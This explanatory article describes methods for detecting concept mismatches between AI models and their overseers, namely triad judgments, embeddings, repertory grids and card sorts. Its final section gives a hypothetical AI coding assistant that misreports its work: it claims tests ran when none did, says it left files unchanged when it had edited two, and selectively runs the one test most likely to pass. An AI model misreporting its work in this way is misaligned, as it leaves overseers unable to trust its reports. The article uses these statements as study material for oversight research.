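# Using human mental-model elicitation methods to detect concept mismatches in AI systems

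## What is a concept mismatch, and why look for one with methods made for people?

Psychologists and interface designers use various tasks to find out how a person divides up a subject, such as which things the person treats as the same kind, which examples seem central, and which things go together. Researchers can give many of the same tasks to an AI model and compare its answers with those of the people who instruct and check it. If the model and the people group, rank or describe the same things differently, and the difference persists when the researcher asks again, there is a concept mismatch.

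Poets call a near rhyme, such as "worm" and "swarm", a "slant rhyme". *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on this and 31 other concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But when asked yes-or-no questions about whether examples were true instances of concepts they had defined correctly, they got a little over a quarter of the answers wrong, where guessing would get half wrong. A poet and such a model could agree on the definition of a slant rhyme and still disagree about which pairs of words qualify. A conversation about poetry wouldn't reveal this unless someone mentioned one of the disputed pairs. These models are now old, and current ones probably make fewer such errors, but a correct definition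 is still weak evidence of a shared concept because a model can give one and still misclassify examples.

A person's definition of a concept is usually good evidence of whether they understand it. Mancoridis and colleagues attribute this to people misunderstanding concepts in few and orderly ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. In their notation, an interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that marks every relevant string (a candidate definition or example) as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that any $f$ in $F_h$ that agrees with $f^*$ on $S$ must be $f^*$. A good exam is a keystone, but its guarantee covers only the members of $F_h$.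 If a model's interpretation can lie outside that set, a perfect score on $S$ does not establish how the model will handle anything outside $S$.

Conversation often fails to reveal concept mismatches between people, too. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Half of the participants were asked about politicians instead of animals. Every question came up twice, and people gave the same answer 88% of the time. Yet statistical clustering of the answers suggested that there are at least ten distinct versions of the concepts behind even common nouns. The chance that two random people shared a version of an animal concept ranged from about 14% to 70%, depending on the animal. Participants were mostly unaware of these differences. Across most levels of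 actual agreement, they guessed that about two-thirds of others would agree with them, even on answers that almost nobody else gave.

*Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without conceptual agreement, and two people with different concepts of "finch" can certainly fill the same bird feeder. A mismatch becomes a problem when one party acts on a word and the other does not look closely at the result. Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025), in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, compared how similarly pairs of descriptive words change a model's output with how similarly human annotators expected them to. When they told Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, to write enthusiastically, its text was more dishonest than its default 97% of the time. A user who reads one lively article is unlikely to notice. *Neologism Learning for Controllability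 and Self-Verbalization* (2025) has an odder example. Researchers trained an invented word to make Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, answer in a single sentence, and when they asked the model for synonyms of that word, its list included "lack". The paper calls words that steer a model in ways people would not guess "machine-only synonyms".

### Concepts, categories and mental models

A concept is what a person or a model uses to treat different things as the same kind, such as "bird" or "deceptive". A category is the set of things a concept applies to. Researchers can't observe concepts directly, so they use elicitation, which means giving someone a structured task and inferring from the answers how that person organises a subject. An overseer is anyone who instructs, evaluates, monitors or corrects an AI system, or labels data for it.

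A "mental model" includes more than concepts. In human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines, the term means a person's inner representation of some part of the world, which guides how the person deals with it. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) gives roughly this definition. A mental model of a thermostat contains concepts such as "target temperature" and beliefs about what turning the dial does to the room. Sorting and similarity tasks elicit the concepts but few of the beliefs.

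The comparison can leave open whether an AI system has mental models in the human sense. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) offers a theory of how a person and an AI system come to interpret the same request differently. It describes the system's side only as a working interpretation of the task, without assuming that this description matches anything inside the system. The paper's term "conceptual misalignment" is looser than "concept mismatch" in one respect, because it applies to a single task. If a system misreads a phrase in a request and one clarifying message corrects it, that is a conceptual misalignment, but it is a concept mismatch only if the system keeps misreading the phrase the same way afterwards.

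Not every category has a strict definition, so comparing categories involves more than comparing their boundaries. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people rate some members of a category as better examples than others (an orange is a better fruit than a squash), a rating psychologists call typicality. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg found in 1978 that membership itself comes in degrees. Rosch's prototype theory holds that categories form around their best examples and don't need a set of features that all members share. The rival exemplar theory holds that people judge a new thing by the particular instances they remember. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) put the old ratings into machine-readable form, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and take no side between the theories. A comparison with AI models hardly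 requires choosing one, because on either theory two parties can agree about the members of a category and disagree about which ones are central.

### Five ways in which concepts can differ

Two parties who share a word may differ over:

- where the boundary lies: whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" under a rule that bans vehicles from a park;
- which members are typical: both call a penguin a bird, but only one treats a robin as a much better example;
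- how fine the groups are: one has a single group for drinking glasses, and the other keeps tumblers and shot glasses apart;
- which features count most: for a poster that should appeal to a five-year-old, one goes by bright colours and the other by how little text there is;
- how stable the grouping is across contexts: a GPS unit is a car "accessory" when the question ends "yes or no?" and stops being one when it ends "no or yes?".

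The ambulance is a standard puzzle for judges, and *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses it because some judges have begun to ask chatbots what contested words mean. *The Counterexample Game* (2026), which studies language models that propose definitions, look for counterexamples and repair the definitions, provides data on a boundary difference. Five people and Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether the same 60 counterexamples were valid. The people accepted 32% of them on average, and the model accepted 60%. Out of 300 comparisons between one person and the model on one item, 108 were disagreements, and in 96 of those the person rejected the counterexample and the model accepted it. If the people and the model had drawn the same boundary and differed only through noise, the disagreements would have split about evenly. Five raters is a small sample, but the 96 to 12 split suggests that the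 model's category of valid counterexamples is wider.

A model can agree with people on which items belong to a category but not on which are typical. Shani and colleagues studied the embeddings of more than 40 models. An embedding gives each word a position in a space where closer words are more similar. Clusters in the embeddings matched human categories well above chance, but for most models the correlation between embedding distances and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. The answers that a model gives may show a different pattern from these internal distances. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), which covers finer groups such as kinds of glass in Italian, the first examples that models named differed from the first that people named. The models did fairly well on an easier test, which checked whether they gave a higher probability to a sentence calling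 a tumbler a type of glass than to the same sentence about a shot glass.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares the properties that people and models give for abstract words, sorted into types such as sensorimotor and social. A model could match people's totals for each type by accident while attaching the properties to the wrong words, so the researchers also checked the match word by word. The models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, shared a pattern that differed from the human one, so asking a second model may not reveal a mismatch in the first.

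A mismatch is by definition a stable difference, which is awkward because a model may not apply a concept consistently. Mancoridis and colleagues had each model produce an instance or a non-instance of a concept and then, in a separate query, classify what it had produced. On a scale from 0 for full consistency to 1 for chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04, although the two had been about equally bad at classifying the researchers' examples. DeepSeek-R1 looks more like a system with a settled concept that differs from the experts', though the experts' examples may just have been harder than its own. It is hard to say what GPT-4o's concept was. It explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that broke it, and then correctly judged that they did not rhyme. A model that groups cases inconsistently does differ from overseers who group them consistently, but a single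 answer from it is no evidence of where its boundary lies.

### The model as participant

The tasks come from decades of research on people. In 1955 the clinical psychologist George Kelly published the repertory grid, a method for eliciting the contrasts, such as warm or cold, that a person uses to distinguish acquaintances. Rosch's ratings followed in the 1970s. In 1983 Philip Johnson-Laird's book *Mental Models* described how people reason using internal models of situations, and researchers in human-computer interaction borrowed the idea to describe what users believe about machines.

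In that field, researchers study human participants' understanding of a machine. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, see promise in having users predict an AI system's decisions and interviewing them afterwards. Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, propose a more exact method. Participants study patient profiles and the verdicts of a mock AI system for diagnosing diabetes, then pick from lists the if-then rules they think it follows. Because the researchers wrote the rules, they can count how many each participant identified correctly and how many they missed.

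The search for concept mismatches reverses this arrangement. The AI model sorts the cards or picks the odd one out, and its overseers do the same task as the comparison group. Schrills and Franke can score a user against rules they wrote themselves, and experts can say who is right about slant rhymes. But for a word like "harmful" there may be no answer key, and if what Marti and colleagues found about finches applies here, the overseers will not all agree with one another. The result then shows only how far the model and its overseers differ, and somebody still has to decide which of them should change.

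The choice of task also affects what comes out. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, the plan for a workshop at the 2027 conference on intelligent user interfaces, sort the existing methods into four families:

| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Talk led by the researcher | interviews, open-text questions |
| Talk led by the participant | think-aloud, teaching the system's workings back |
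| Structured judgments | comprehension scales, prediction tests |
| Things the participant makes | free drawings, card sorts |

*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviews 88 studies that elicit people's mental models of AI systems. Some of the studies evaluate one system, and others probe lay theories about a whole class of systems. The review found that researchers choose their methods more by the type of system and the habits of their own community than by any theory of mental models, and it ends with nine guidelines for choosing more deliberately. According to the review, each method rests on its own assumptions about what counts as a mental model, which makes results hard to compare. An interview, for instance, assumes that people can put their model into words, while a prediction test assumes only that the model shows in their guesses. The same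 problem arises when the participant is a machine. If a card sort and an interview give different pictures of the same AI model, it would be hasty to call the model inconsistent, because the two tasks may have measured different things.

Language models made it practical to use methods designed for people on AI systems. An ordinary image classifier returns a label and takes no instructions, so a comparison with people has to use its labels or internal activity. A language model can take nearly the same written instructions as a human participant. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), an early example, gave models questionnaire statements such as "I am the life of the party" with a standard rating scale, and took the rating each model made most probable as its answer. It presented each statement separately so that earlier statements could not influence later answers, which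 is hard to arrange with a person filling in a form. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asks models what probability from 0 to 100 a given word or phrase stands for, a question that people could answer without any rewording. The human data for such a comparison may already exist. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) takes its human values from studies going back to 1967, which together give a value of about 85% for "very likely".

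In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 language models 138 insurance disputes that 1,338 people had already judged, such as whether a GPS unit is a car accessory. People could also answer "can't decide", but the models were limited to yes or no, and the researchers read the verdict from the probabilities of the first word. They also asked each question in nine forms, for example with the options reversed or with a negation. These small changes could overturn a model's verdict, and agreement with people was moderate at best. The human answers came from an earlier study that used only one format, so we don't know how much the nine forms would have changed people's answers.

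## What can triad judgments reveal about a model's concepts?

A yes-or-no question about a GPS unit tests one point on the boundary of one category. Triad judgments are broader because participants compare items by similarity, without being given category names. In one common form, a participant sees three items, such as a robin, a penguin and a bat, and picks the odd one out, which amounts to picking the most similar pair. In the other, the participant picks which of two items is more like a third. Neither question has a correct answer, so the choice depends on how the participant judges similarity. A single choice is weak evidence, but a researcher can use a few thousand to estimate one embedding for the people and another for the model, then see where the two differ.

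### Why make participants choose?

In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023), people rated pairs of tools and reptiles on a seven-point scale from "extremely dissimilar" to "extremely similar". One person's 5 on such a scale may be another's 3, and a language model that never went below 4 would seem to find everything alike, even if it ranked the pairs exactly as people do. A triad judgment is a forced choice, so it needs no scale. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* that it also doesn't require participants to know how similar two things seem to them. Participants only have to judge which pair is more alike.

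Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011) say in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel* that making choices tires people less than giving ratings. Jamieson and Nowak, in *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, cite research in which people found long runs of triads tedious. A language model can answer each triad in a fresh session, so boredom isn't a problem.

A drawback of triad judgments is that participants must answer even when they have little to go on. Tamuz and colleagues asked people questions such as whether the letter "e" is more like "i" or "p". Two people agreed on a random triad of letters 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even so, the embedding built from these answers separated vowels from consonants.

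Triad tasks with and without a reference item may not measure quite the same thing. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022), in *VICE*, suspect that a reference item steers the choice, because the participant may take its most prominent feature and ask only which candidate has more of it. Without a reference, the participant chooses among three pairs, and a single feature is less likely to determine the answer.

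The wording of the question can also affect the choice. *From photos to sketches* deliberately gave no advice on how to find the odd one out. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* had separate groups judge the same 190 objects by how they look, what they are for, or where one would find them. If the question doesn't specify a kind of similarity, a model and its overseers may disagree only because they interpreted "similar" differently, so a researcher who cares about one kind should name it in the question.

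### From choices to an embedding

The simplest summary of the answers is a similarity matrix. For each pair of items, the researcher takes all the trials in which both appeared and computes the share in which the third item was the odd one out. This works for small sets, but large sets have too many triads to ask about. The standard example is THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 nameable objects. Covering every triad once would take 1.06 billion judgments, according to *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*. The first large study, *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019), had 1,450,119 judgments. Each pair of objects therefore came up about two and a half times, which is far too few to compute a share.

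An embedding gets around this by assuming that an item keeps the same position in every question, so that answers about a robin and a hammer also help to place the robin relative to a spoon. The method of Zheng and colleagues, SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding), gives each item $i$ a list of numbers $x_i$, one per feature. The similarity of two items is their dot product, $s_{ij} = \sum_f x_{if}\,x_{jf}$, which is large when both items score high on the same features. The probability that a participant picks $i$ and $j$ as the similar pair, leaving $k$ as the odd one out, is

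$$P(i,j \mid i,j,k) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}.$$

*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) still uses the rule to derive human dimensions for aligning models that handle both images and text.

Take two features, "bird" and "flies", and suppose that a person and a model have these values:

| | Robin | Penguin | Bat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
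| Model | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |

For the person, the similarity is 2·2 + 1·0 = 4 for robin and penguin, 1 for robin and bat, and 0 for penguin and bat. The probability that the person picks the bat as the odd one out is therefore $e^4/(e^4+e^1+e^0)$, or 0.94. For the model, robin and bat have the similarity of 4, so it picks the penguin, also with probability 0.94. Both would answer correctly that robins and bats fly and that penguins are birds, so a quiz on these facts would not reveal that the model gives flying more weight than the person does.

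The reference form, which asks whether one item is more like a second or a third, can miss this disagreement because only one of the three possible questions exposes it. Asked whether a robin is more like a penguin or a bat, the person will probably choose the penguin and the model the bat. But both will probably choose the robin when asked whether a bat is more like a robin or a penguin, and again when asked whether a penguin is more like a robin or a bat.

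In a real study the researcher has the choices and must find the numbers. SPoSE looks for the non-negative values that maximise

$$\sum_{t} \log P(\text{choice}_t) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i,f} x_{if}.$$

The first part favours values that make the observed choices probable. The second part is a penalty that pushes values towards zero, and the researcher tunes its strength $\lambda$ on held-out data. Without these constraints, the individual features would have no fixed meaning, because rotating all the points together about the origin leaves their dot products unchanged. A "bird" axis could become any mixture of "bird" and "flies". Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and kept the 49 that did not shrink to nearly zero. A typical object had non-zero values on 14 of them. Many of the dimensions are easy to name, such as "animate", "food" or "made of metal".

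*Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* reports a test of whether the fitting procedure invents such dimensions, using 28 dimensions derived from videos of people doing things. Twenty-one new participants rated 20 of the videos on each dimension, and the similarities computed from their ratings correlated at 0.78 with those computed from the fitted values.

The exact list of dimensions is less reliable. When Zheng and colleagues refitted their data from different random starting points, about 39 of the 49 dimensions, on average, had a close match between any two fits. VICE, a later method that estimates how certain each value is, predicted people's choices as well as SPoSE did, with an average of 44 dimensions instead of 52. If a human dimension seems to be absent from a model, the researcher should refit both embeddings before concluding much from its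 absence.

Ordinal embedding, the usual method for the reference form, works with distances. The version by Tamuz and colleagues sets the probability that item $a$ is more like $b$ than $c$ at

$$\hat p = \frac{\mu + \delta_{ac}}{2\mu + \delta_{ab} + \delta_{ac}},$$

where $\delta$ is the squared distance between two points and $\mu$ is a small constant that keeps the fit stable. In the example, with $\mu$ at zero, the person's robin is at squared distance 1 from the penguin and 4 from the bat, so the probability of "penguin" is 4/5. The crowd-kernel loss is the average of $\log(1/\hat p)$ over the answers. "Penguin" costs 0.22 here and "bat" would cost 1.61. The algorithm moves the points about until the average cost stops falling.

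The axes of the resulting map have no meaning, since rotating the map changes no distances. When $\mu$ is zero, enlarging the map doesn't change any probabilities either. In SPoSE, by contrast, doubling every value in the example raises the probability from 0.94 to more than 0.999. A participant who always answers the same way gets larger values than one who wavers.

Both embeddings should be tested on judgments that weren't used to fit them before anyone interprets them. Suresh and colleagues fitted 90% of their human judgments and predicted the rest with 75% accuracy, which was also how often two people agreed. Zheng and colleagues collected 25 new answers to each of 1,000 triads. SPoSE predicted 63.7% of these answers, where guessing would get a third right and the best possible predictor about 67.3%. For a harder test, they chose 48 objects from different categories, removed every training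 triad that contained two of them, and refitted the model. It still predicted 59.2% of the choices.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million judgments each from GPT-3.5 and an early Gemini model and fitted SPoSE to both. The embeddings reached 87% and 86% of the best possible accuracy for the two models, compared with 95% for people. Some of the difference between a human embedding and a model's may therefore come from SPoSE's poorer fit to the model's judgments.

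Earlier, 12,340 people had judged the same 4.7 million triads, and their answers are now the usual human benchmark. They saw photographs without labels, whereas a text-only model gets words or descriptions, and words can be ambiguous. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, gave 77 models the names of 128 THINGS objects, including "mouse" (the rodent) and "computer screen". A model that puts these two together may have ordinary concepts of both animals and computers but have read "mouse" as the computer device.

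### How many judgments are enough?

With few items, a researcher can ask about every triad. Twenty items make 1,140 triads, and one of the datasets that Muttenthaler and colleagues used to test VICE covers all 7,140 triads of 36 foods. Studies with more items ask about only a sample of the possible triads.

Jamieson and Nowak proved a lower limit for the reference form. Suppose that $k$ items already have positions in a space of $d$ dimensions and a new one is added. To place it, one must at least rank the $k$ items by their distance from it. The number of possible rankings grows like $k^{2d}$, and each answer supplies at most one bit, so the new item needs a number of answers proportional to $d \log k$. For $n$ items, the total is proportional to $d\,n\log n$. Random questions can't reach this limit if the aim is to determine the answer to every possible triad, because one would have to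 ask nearly all of them.

Most studies don't need to be certain about every triad. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016) shows that a number of random, noisy answers proportional to $d\,n\log n$ is enough to predict new answers, where $n$ is the number of items and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the embedding.

Studdiford and colleagues used this result to plan their study. They give a minimum of 26,900 judgments per model for 128 items in 30 dimensions. They collected 35,000 and held out a fifth for testing, which left 28,000 for fitting, just above the minimum. The formula in their main text squares the logarithm, which would raise the minimum to 188,160. The square is almost certainly a misprint, because it appears in neither their appendix nor the bound in Jain and colleagues, and without it the formula gives 30 × 128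 × 7 = 26,880, close to their figure.

That line is approximate, because the theory gives only how the number grows and leaves out a constant multiplier. In their work on VICE, Muttenthaler and colleagues derive a bound for the odd-one-out form that includes the constants. For 128 items in 30 dimensions, it takes about 309,000 judgments to guarantee that accuracy on new triads is at most ten percentage points below accuracy on the fitted ones. This is a worst case, and fewer judgments are usually enough in practice. Still, when they fitted SPoSE to a twentieth of the THINGS training data, it did only slightly better than guessing, while VICE did much better. Suresh and colleagues collected 3,600 judgments for 30 words in three dimensions, about eight times what $d\,n\log_2 n$ gives.

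A better guide is to track accuracy on held-out triads and stop collecting judgments when more data no longer raises it. Even that can be too early for finding mismatches. With the THINGS objects, accuracy had levelled off by 1.46 million judgments, but the number of dimensions kept rising, from 49 to 66 in the full dataset. The additional dimensions matter little for predicting the average triad, but an overseer might care a great deal about one of them.

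Selecting informative triads reduces the number of answers needed. The algorithm of Tamuz and colleagues starts with ten random triads about each object, then 25 times selects a triad predicted to be especially informative. This was enough for sets of a few hundred objects in three dimensions. But later triads depend on earlier answers, so a model and its overseers would get different tests unless the researcher gave both the same list.

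### What the comparison measures hide

Suppose that the person and the model above also judge a hammer, a saw and a spanner. Both give these a value of 3 on a third feature, "tool", and zero on the others. They still disagree about the bat exactly as before, but the usual measures of agreement change a great deal:

| Measure | Three animals | Animals and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Triads with the same likeliest answer | 0 of 1 | 19 of 20 |
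| Correlation of similarity matrices | −0.04 | 0.95 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.73 | 0.93 |

(The 19 include four triads on which neither party has a preference.)

Triad accuracy is the share of triads in which the model picks the same item as a person. It depends heavily on which triads the researcher chooses. Of the 128 objects that Studdiford and colleagues used, 20 are animals, so only one in 300 random triads contains nothing but animals, or about 117 in 35,000 questions. A model could therefore group animals very strangely with almost no loss of accuracy.

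The measure also counts every miss equally. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues contrast "cat, dog, candelabra", where the answer is obvious, with "knife, table, candelabra", where people differ. A miss on the first triad is much stronger evidence of a concept mismatch. One remedy is to compare the full distribution of answers to each triad, as the VICE work does, but this requires repeated answers from many people.

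Researchers report a noise ceiling to account for human disagreement. For THINGS, it is about 67%, the average share of people who gave the most popular answer. A model can reach it only by always choosing the majority answer. If people split 70/20/10 on a triad, a model that chooses the majority answer agrees with a random person 70% of the time, but a second random person agrees with the first only 54% of the time. A model that behaved exactly like another participant would therefore fall short of the ceiling. The agreement between two people, which Suresh and colleagues report, is a fairer target for such a model.

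A deeper problem with the ceiling is that Zheng and colleagues pool everyone's answers, which doesn't separate people who waver from people who consistently disagree with one another. If a third of overseers always group by one feature and the rest by another, the ceiling drops as though all of them were guessing. This could well happen, since Marti and colleagues found several versions of common concepts among their participants. A model near the ceiling agrees with the majority of the sample, which may not include a particular overseer.

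Correlating two similarity matrices uses every pair at once. The choice of coefficient matters, since the three animals alone score 0.5 instead of −0.04 if the researcher correlates ranks. A high correlation also doesn't show which features produce it. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog that is closer to a cow than to a car, which could be due to animacy, naturalness, size or shape. In the paper's simulations, correlation often failed to detect features that contributed little to overall similarity. The paper's own method first splits the matrix into non-negative dimensions and then tests each one separately, and it found many of the features that correlation missed. Splitting the matrix first therefore seems better for finding a mismatch like the bat.

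Procrustes analysis lays one embedding over the other, after rotating, scaling and shifting it for the best fit. Studdiford and colleagues compute

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared distances left over}}{\text{total variation in the human embedding}}.$$

Two unrelated clouds of 128 points, scattered evenly in 30 dimensions, should score roughly 0.16 rather than zero, because there are so many ways to rotate one towards the other. Shuffling the item labels and recomputing the score gives the baseline for a given pair of embeddings. Scaling removes any overall difference in size between the embeddings. In a SPoSE embedding, that difference would indicate that one party answers more consistently.

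All of these measures can be applied to either a model's answers or its internal activity. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues used the internal activity of image models, finding which two of three images had the most similar patterns and taking the third as the odd one out. A language model can be tested either way, and the results can differ. Du and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between the similarities in Llama 3.1's answers and those in its internal activity, and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, a model that also takes images. The answers are probably better evidence for predicting what a model will do when someone instructs it.

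### Repertory grids and laddering

A triad choice shows that the model set the penguin apart, but the researcher has to infer why. In Kelly's repertory grid, the researcher asks for the reason. The participant looks at three items and says how two of them are alike and differ from the third. The person in the example might say that robins and penguins are birds and bats are mammals, while the model might say that robins and bats fly and penguins don't. Kelly called such a contrast a construct. The participant then judges every item in the study on that construct, using a tick or a blank in Kelly's original version and usually a rating in later ones. The researcher presents new triads until the participant offers no new constructs. The finished grid has a row for each construct and a column for each item.

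A language model can do all of this too, preferably with a fresh session for the placements. The placements can show that a model and an overseer use the same words differently. Both may offer "evasive" versus "direct" as a contrast between chatbot replies, but put different replies at the "evasive" end. The placements also test the stated reason. If the model gives flying as its reason for a choice, its placements on "flies" should predict its choices in other animal triads. If they don't, it probably used a different criterion.

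The grid has two problems that triads avoid. Participants may use the rating scales differently, and the grid will miss any feature that someone uses without having a word for it. Running both tasks on the same items helps reveal these features, because a dimension in the embedding that matches no construct in the grid is a candidate for one.

Laddering, which Kelly's student Dennis Hinkle introduced in 1965, starts from a construct and works upwards to the reasons it matters to the participant. The researcher asks which end of the contrast the participant prefers and why, then asks why that reason matters, and continues until the participant has no further reason to give. Asking "how can you tell?" leads downwards, to the concrete signs the participant uses.

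A triad study can count an overseer and a model as agreeing even when they disagree about which kind of reply is better. For example, two of three draft replies to a question about the safe dose of a painkiller might give a number, while the third sends the user to a pharmacist. The overseer and the model both pick the third as the odd one out and explain that it withholds the number. But when asked which kind of reply is better, the overseer prefers the number because someone in pain at night needs an answer they can use, while the model prefers the referral because a wrong dose could do serious harm.

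## What does card sorting show when a model does it?

In a card sort, the participant gets a stack of cards, each with the name or description of one item, and puts them into groups. The participant has to decide where one group ends and the next begins, whereas triad judgments only show which items the participant finds alike. Psychologists devised card sorting to study how people organise their knowledge, and designers now use it to decide which website pages belong under which menu. A language model can do the same task from a typed list.

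In an open sort, participants make and name their own groups. In a closed sort, the researcher supplies the groups, and in a hybrid sort, participants can also add their own. A closed sort suits an overseer who wants to check a particular word, such as "deceptive" in an instruction, because the model and the people both judge which cards from the same set belong under that word. An open sort can reveal distinctions that the overseer didn't think to ask about.

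In *Card Sorting*, Wood and Wood (2008) recommend starting with an open sort. They know of a project in which people refused to take part in a closed sort because the categories made so little sense to them. A language model would probably sort the cards anyway, so a completed closed sort doesn't show that the categories make much sense to it.

The text on the cards also affects the result. Adepegba (2026), in *Card Sorting in the Age of AI*, warns that people tend to put "Employee Directory", "Employee Benefits" and "Employee Training" together because of the shared word. If a model does the same, the two sorts will agree without revealing much about anyone's concepts. Wood and Wood advise adding a description of each item, so that all participants have the same thing in mind.

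### From groups to clusters

People rarely make exactly the same groups in an open sort, or give them the same names. Researchers therefore set the names aside and count pairs. For cards $i$ and $j$, the entry in the similarity matrix is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{\text{people who put } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the same group}}{\text{people who saw both } i \text{ and } j}.$$

The formula comes from *Card Sorting with Fewer Cards and the Same Mental Models* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2025). It divides by the number of people who saw both cards because half of the study's 160 participants sorted only a random 30 of the 50 cards. Seeing fewer cards changed some of the groups. Among people sorting electrical goods, "small" and "large" each appeared eight times in the group names of those who saw 30 cards, and never in the names of those who saw all 50. A model and its overseers should therefore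 sort the same cards.

The next step is to turn the matrix into clusters. Wood and Wood use a method that produces a tree. Cards that people often paired sit on neighbouring branches, and the researcher combines adjacent branches to get broader groups. Kuric and colleagues use k-means, which divides the cards around a chosen number of centres. To choose the number, they look for the point at which adding another cluster no longer makes the clusters much tighter.

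Clustering can hide disagreement. Suppose ten people sort eight cards, and all of them put cards 1 to 3 in one group and 5 to 8 in another. Six people put card 4 in the first group, and four put it in the second. Card 4 then has a similarity of 0.6 to card 1 and 0.4 to card 5, and the clusters are 1 to 4 and 5 to 8, as they would be if all ten people had put card 4 in the first group. If a model puts card 4 in the second group, its sort doesn't match the clusters, and only the similarity matrix shows that four of the ten people put the card there too.

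### How many people should sort the cards?

The usual advice is to run a card sort with 15 to 30 people. Much of this advice goes back to a 2004 conference poster by Tullis and Wood. According to *10 Things to Know about Card Sorting*, an article from the user-research firm MeasuringU, they resampled one sort by 168 people, drawing smaller groups at random to see how well their results held up. In a column that year, quoted in Scheid's mailing-list post *Card Sorting* (2004), the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen gave a correlation of 0.90 for 15 people, 0.95 for 30 and 0.98 for 60. Nielsen was comfortable stopping at 15, while Wood and Wood advise 25 to 30.

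Tullis and Wood used only one set of cards, and the number of people needed depends on the cards. To reach a correlation of 0.90, Kuric and colleagues needed 5 people to sort 50 electrical goods but 14 to sort 50 banking terms. To reach 0.95, they needed 8 and 22 people, respectively.

These figures concern the matrix as a whole, but a concept mismatch may involve only one kind of card. If 12 out of 15 people put a card under "deceptive", the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such people who would do so runs from about 55% to 93%. In MeasuringU's example, 32 of 70 people put a card in one category, and the interval still runs from 35% to 58%. An overseer who cares about a few contested cards therefore needs more people than a designer planning a menu.

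### One misplaced card

Suppose that a programmer asks an AI assistant to repair a website, and the assistant makes eight statements about the work:

| Card | Statement | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I ran all the tests." | It ran none. |
| 2 | "I didn't touch any other files." | It had just changed two. |
| 3 | "The manual recommends this setting." | It had just read the manual's advice against it. |
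| 4 | "Every test I ran passed." | It ran one test out of forty, the one most likely to pass. |
| 5 | "I couldn't fix the login page." | True. |
| 6 | "I guessed the date format." | True. |
| 7 | "The site will be back by noon." | An honest estimate that turned out wrong. |
| 8 | "I don't know why the site is slow." | True. |

In a closed sort, people put cards 1 to 4 under "deceptive" and cards 5 to 8 under "not deceptive". A model sorts the same cards the same way, except that it puts card 4, which is literally true but misleading, under "not deceptive".

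Eight cards make 28 pairs:

| | Model puts them together | Model puts them apart |
|---|---|---|
| People put them together | 9 | 3 |
| People put them apart | 4 | 12 |

The two sorts agree on 21 of the 28 pairs (9 placed together in both and 12 placed apart in both), so raw pair agreement is 0.75. All seven disagreements involve card 4, which the model grouped with 5, 6, 7 and 8 instead of 1, 2 and 3.

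Some of this agreement would arise by chance. The people put 12 pairs together and 16 apart, and the model put 13 together and 15 apart. If someone shuffled the cards but kept the group sizes, the two sorts would on average agree on 12 × 13/28 = 5.57 pairs as together and 16 × 15/28 = 8.57 as apart, or 14.14 in all. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the sorts actually fill:

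$$\text{ARI} = \frac{21 - 14.14}{28 - 14.14} \approx 0.49.$$

A score of 1 means identical groups, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

An overseer learns more from which card the model placed differently than from the score of 0.49. The score would be the same if the model had agreed about card 4 but put card 1, an outright lie, under "not deceptive", and a model that did this would miss outright lies. It would also be the same if the only disagreement had been that the model called card 5, a frank admission of failure, deceptive. That error would lead to false alarms about honest reports.

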